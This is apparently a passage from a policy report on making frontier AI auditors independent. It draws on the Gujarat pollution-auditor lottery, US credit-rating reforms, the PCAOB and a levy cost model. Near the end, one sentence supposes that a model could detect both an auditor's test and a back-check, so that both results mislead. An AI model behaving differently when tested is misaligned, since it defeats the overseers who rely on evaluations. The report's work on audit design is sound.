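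A secret test can stop being secret the first time anyone uses it, because the questions pass through the developer's servers. The auditor could run the model on a computer that the developer can't monitor, but the developer would then have to trust the auditor with the model. Otherwise the auditor can write new questions for each test, or get the developer to promise in writing not to store the questions. The developer should still be able to challenge a result, so the auditor could show the developer a few of the questions afterwards and stop using those.

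### Rotating AI auditors

Article 31 of the AI Act has no equivalent of the three-year limit on lead auditors of medical devices. Notified bodies could adopt such a limit voluntarily, and so could frontier auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period when people move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, so that auditors don't review a company they recently left or will soon join.

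Compulsory rotation of audit firms would be difficult while so few are qualified. If five firms could audit a frontier developer and two had recently advised it, only three would be eligible, and the developer would have used all three after two changes. Learning a developer's internal systems may also take months, and the new auditor would be least familiar with them just as a new model came out.

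Changing auditors should cause less loss of knowledge in AI auditing than in accounting, because much of an AI auditor's work consists of test programs that a successor can rerun on the first day. But a successor that only reruns those programs will miss whatever its predecessor missed. It would do better to write and run some tests of its own before reading the earlier report.

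## Independent assignment and payment of certifiers

Rotation makes a company change its auditor periodically, but the company still picks the next one. A more thorough remedy is to have someone else choose and pay the certifier. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The US Congress also considered this approach for mortgage-bond ratings, where it would have been far harder to carry out.

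### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

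Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Auditors and factories told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees. Since a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody acted on them.

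In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

| Change | How it worked | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot | Shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Central payment | A common fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the result | Payment for good news, and fees too low to cover the work |
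| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without notice, typically ten days later | Invented readings |
| Accuracy pay (2010 only) | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000 | Careless work for a guaranteed fee |

The researchers also sent the colleges to back-check some plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59 per cent of plants above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, with 73 per cent between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Auditors also overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, perhaps because making up a passable number was cheaper than taking a real measurement.

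Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come just from attracting better auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the difference, and when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent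 of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. However, they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

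### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show how much each of the first three changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They have weaker evidence about the effects of individual changes. When bonuses for accuracy began in 2010, reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system and stayed flat at the others. This suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but something else might have changed at the same time. Audit firms also appear to have become more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges back-checked one of their clients there.

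Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor whom nobody checked could have kept the extra money and invented the readings as before. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If clients still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, despite back-checks. If a lottery assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements, auditors still can't afford to take them. A government that copied only the lottery might therefore get much less than the 80 per cent reduction.

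The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. These figures depend on uncertain estimates of pollution damage. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked.

The regulator approved changes to the scheme in 2012, according to the research funder 3ie, and issued new rules in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the experimenters' research network, describes software that now assigns auditors at random across the state. Plants pay a fixed price. Since the scheme covers the whole state, no control group remains to show whether it works as well as the experiment did. J-PAL also reports that plants in the experiment cut air and water pollution by 28 per cent, but the original results for air were less certain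 than this suggests.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) extended random assignment to environmental audits nationally. The rules leave the fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, so companies may still choose their auditors for some purposes. If an official's report contradicts the auditor's, the official's prevails, so officials can overrule honest audits as well as correct bad ones.

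### A lottery for credit ratings

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop banks from choosing who first rated their mortgage bonds and similar products. The amendment, by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker, would have created a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to assign the agency. According to Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board*, the board would have had to consider assigning agencies by lottery or rotation, and issuers could not have requested a particular one. Issuers could still have bought further ratings from agencies of their choice.

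Congress took the board out of the final Dodd-Frank Act after an outcry from the rating industry (Dyess, 2015, *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*). Section 939F instead told the SEC to study the idea for two years and then set up an assignment system if it considered one "necessary or appropriate in the public interest". If the SEC did set one up, it had to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one.

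The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) asked how to set the fees, whether assignment might be unconstitutional, and whether investors would think the government was vouching for the ratings. The SEC published the study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it compared an assignment system with other ways of paying agencies and with changes to an existing disclosure rule, and recommended a meeting to discuss them. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in May 2013 but never set up the assignment system. Section 939F is still law and appears in the U.S. Code as *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, a draft bill from the 2021–22 Congress, would have revived the board and extended it to companies' ratings.

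Industry opposition and the SEC's freedom to do nothing largely explain the outcome, but the design also had practical problems. In 2011 eight agencies could officially rate these products, and the largest three had issued 94 per cent of the outstanding ratings. An equal lottery would have given five-eighths of new deals to the other five, which had issued about 6 per cent. Dyess, who favours the board despite its side effects, suggests a fund to pay smaller agencies while they gain experience. Alternatively, the board could have assigned work in proportion to each agency's number of staff, much as the Gujarat researchers did. The big three would then have kept most of the work, but no issuer could have rewarded them for leniency.

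The back-checks would have been harder to reproduce for credit ratings. A college can measure a factory's smoke again within days, but a board might need ten years of defaults to tell which agency had rated most accurately. Until then, assigned agencies would have had guaranteed work and little reason to do it well.

The US instead adopted disclosure and closer supervision. Under Rule 17g-5, which predates Dodd-Frank, an issuer must let other agencies see the data it gives to the agency it hires, so that they can publish competing ratings. They have published few, since nobody pays them to. Dodd-Frank created an SEC office to inspect the agencies every year, and rules from 2014 bar sales staff from rating decisions. The EU introduced compulsory rotation of agencies for some complex products. Issuers still generally choose and pay their agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports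 that the three largest agencies earned 91 per cent of the industry's revenue.

### Milder designs

A public body can collect a levy from all the companies in an industry and pay the certifiers itself. If it also appoints them, the arrangement is close to the Gujarat system. In a version of this, nearly all English councils let a national body appoint their auditors and set the fees, so a council can't easily choose a lenient firm. But for the financial year 2022–23, only five of 467 local bodies had audited accounts by the deadline. Too few firms wanted the work after years of low fees and growing demands on auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, at a fee nearly twice what plants were paying on average.

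A regulator could instead let the company propose a certifier but keep the power to veto its choice. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can do this when it orders a bank to commission a review by a "skilled person". The bank pays, but the authority must approve its choice of reviewer or can appoint one itself. A veto takes little effort and lets the regulator exclude firms that are obviously unqualified or have a conflict of interest. It is less effective against a lenient firm with a clean record, because the regulator would need evidence to justify its refusal.

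Disclosing refused and abandoned applications leaves the choice of certifier with the company but shows when it has shopped around. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three big rating agencies on mortgage bonds. Issuers had to pay for an initial review even if they then hired someone else, so an agency no longer lost its whole fee by being strict. The agencies also had to disclose the deals they had reviewed, which let investors see which agencies an issuer had dropped. Companies can have innocent reasons for leaving a certifier, such as price or delay, and US rules on financial auditors deal with this fairly well. A listed company that changes auditor must disclose recent disagreements, and the departing auditor writes a letter stating whether it accepts the company's account. A similar rule for certifiers would also have to cover informal consultations.

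The fourth design supervises auditors without changing who hires them. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit overseen by the SEC. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers provides most of its funding, so it doesn't depend on money from the firms it inspects.

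There is some evidence that the inspections work. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those the board could inspect with those in countries that refused to allow it. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. But an oversight board can be corrupted too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect from current and former board employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

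### Proposals for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They also propose standard contract terms to prevent auditor shopping, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on developers. In the meantime, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of auditors' work. If AI companies provided most of that money, the assessors would have a conflict of interest similar to the auditors'.

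Langenbucher proposes accreditation and independence rules for AI certifiers, modelled on those for notified bodies. She also proposes that each client set up a body similar to an audit committee, partly to help specialists from different fields understand one another. If that body also hired the certifier, the managers responsible for launching a product would no longer choose who checks it, although their company still would.

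The British government has concentrated on building the auditing profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but found that specialist third-party firms were a fairly small part of it. The government planned a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards professional certification, along with an £11 million innovation fund. These measures could increase the number of competent auditors, but they don't change who hires them.

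Proposals in the United States differ more widely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, describes plans for certifying organisations, a single independent testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors working inside AI companies. It warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A single testing body would end shopping for certifiers, but nobody would notice its mistakes unless someone else repeated some of its tests.

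### What a levy might cost

Suppose six frontier developers have a combined annual revenue of $180 billion, and a public body wants to pay for a fixed programme of audits each year. The prices below are invented, but the full audits would fit the moderate level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe.

| Item | Number a year | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit of a developer | 6 | $2 million | $12 million |
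| Shorter review after a major release | 6 | $500,000 | $3 million |
| Back-check of one of these audits or reviews | 3 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| Administration and reserve | | | $1.8 million |
| Total | | | $18 million |

A levy of 0.01 per cent of revenue would cover this. A developer with revenue of $60 billion would pay $6 million, and one with $600 million would pay $60,000. The result of a developer's audit would not affect how much it owed.

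Cost is therefore a weak objection for companies of this size, but the fixed number of audits could be a problem. If each developer made four major releases a year, the body would have to carry out 24 shorter reviews instead of six. It would need another $9 million, raising the levy to 0.015 per cent, or it would have to leave most releases unreviewed. It could instead charge developers for each release, but they would then have a reason to classify major releases as minor.

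### Few developers and few auditors

A lottery can work even with few auditors, because it removes the reward for leniency however many there are. The draw doesn't have to happen every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as it would at a frontier developer.

But a shortage of auditors would make a public body reluctant to expel a bad one, as already happens with notified bodies. A lottery may also assign a specialist in biological weapons to a developer whose main weakness is computer security. The public body could assign a team with several specialties, but with so few experts, conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid.

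The choice of back-checker also matters. In Gujarat the colleges could never audit the plants in the study, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. Public institutes that already test AI models could do the back-checks on AI auditors. Suppose an auditor reports that a model refused 98 per cent of 500 dangerous requests, and an institute finds that the same version refuses only 90 per cent of 200 similar ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and the auditor would have to explain it. But the developer would have to preserve the version for the institute to test, and if the model detected both tests, both results could be misleading. Paying auditors for agreeing with back-checks could also do harm, because an auditor who found a danger that the institute had missed would lose money.

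Favouritism is a more serious objection than cost. If one public body assigns all the work, auditors will want to please it instead of the developers. A government might want a national champion to pass, or a company it is quarrelling with to fail. In Gujarat the software leaves officials no discretion over who audits each plant, and a public draw could remove that discretion for AI auditors too. Officials would still decide which firms may enter the draw, so the criteria would have to be public and rejected firms would need a right of appeal.

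Disclosure doesn't need a new fund or a large supply of auditors. A law could require each frontier developer to name publicly every auditor it had engaged or consulted in the past three years, and to publish a letter from any that left before finishing. There are only a handful of these developers, so journalists and investors could read every letter.
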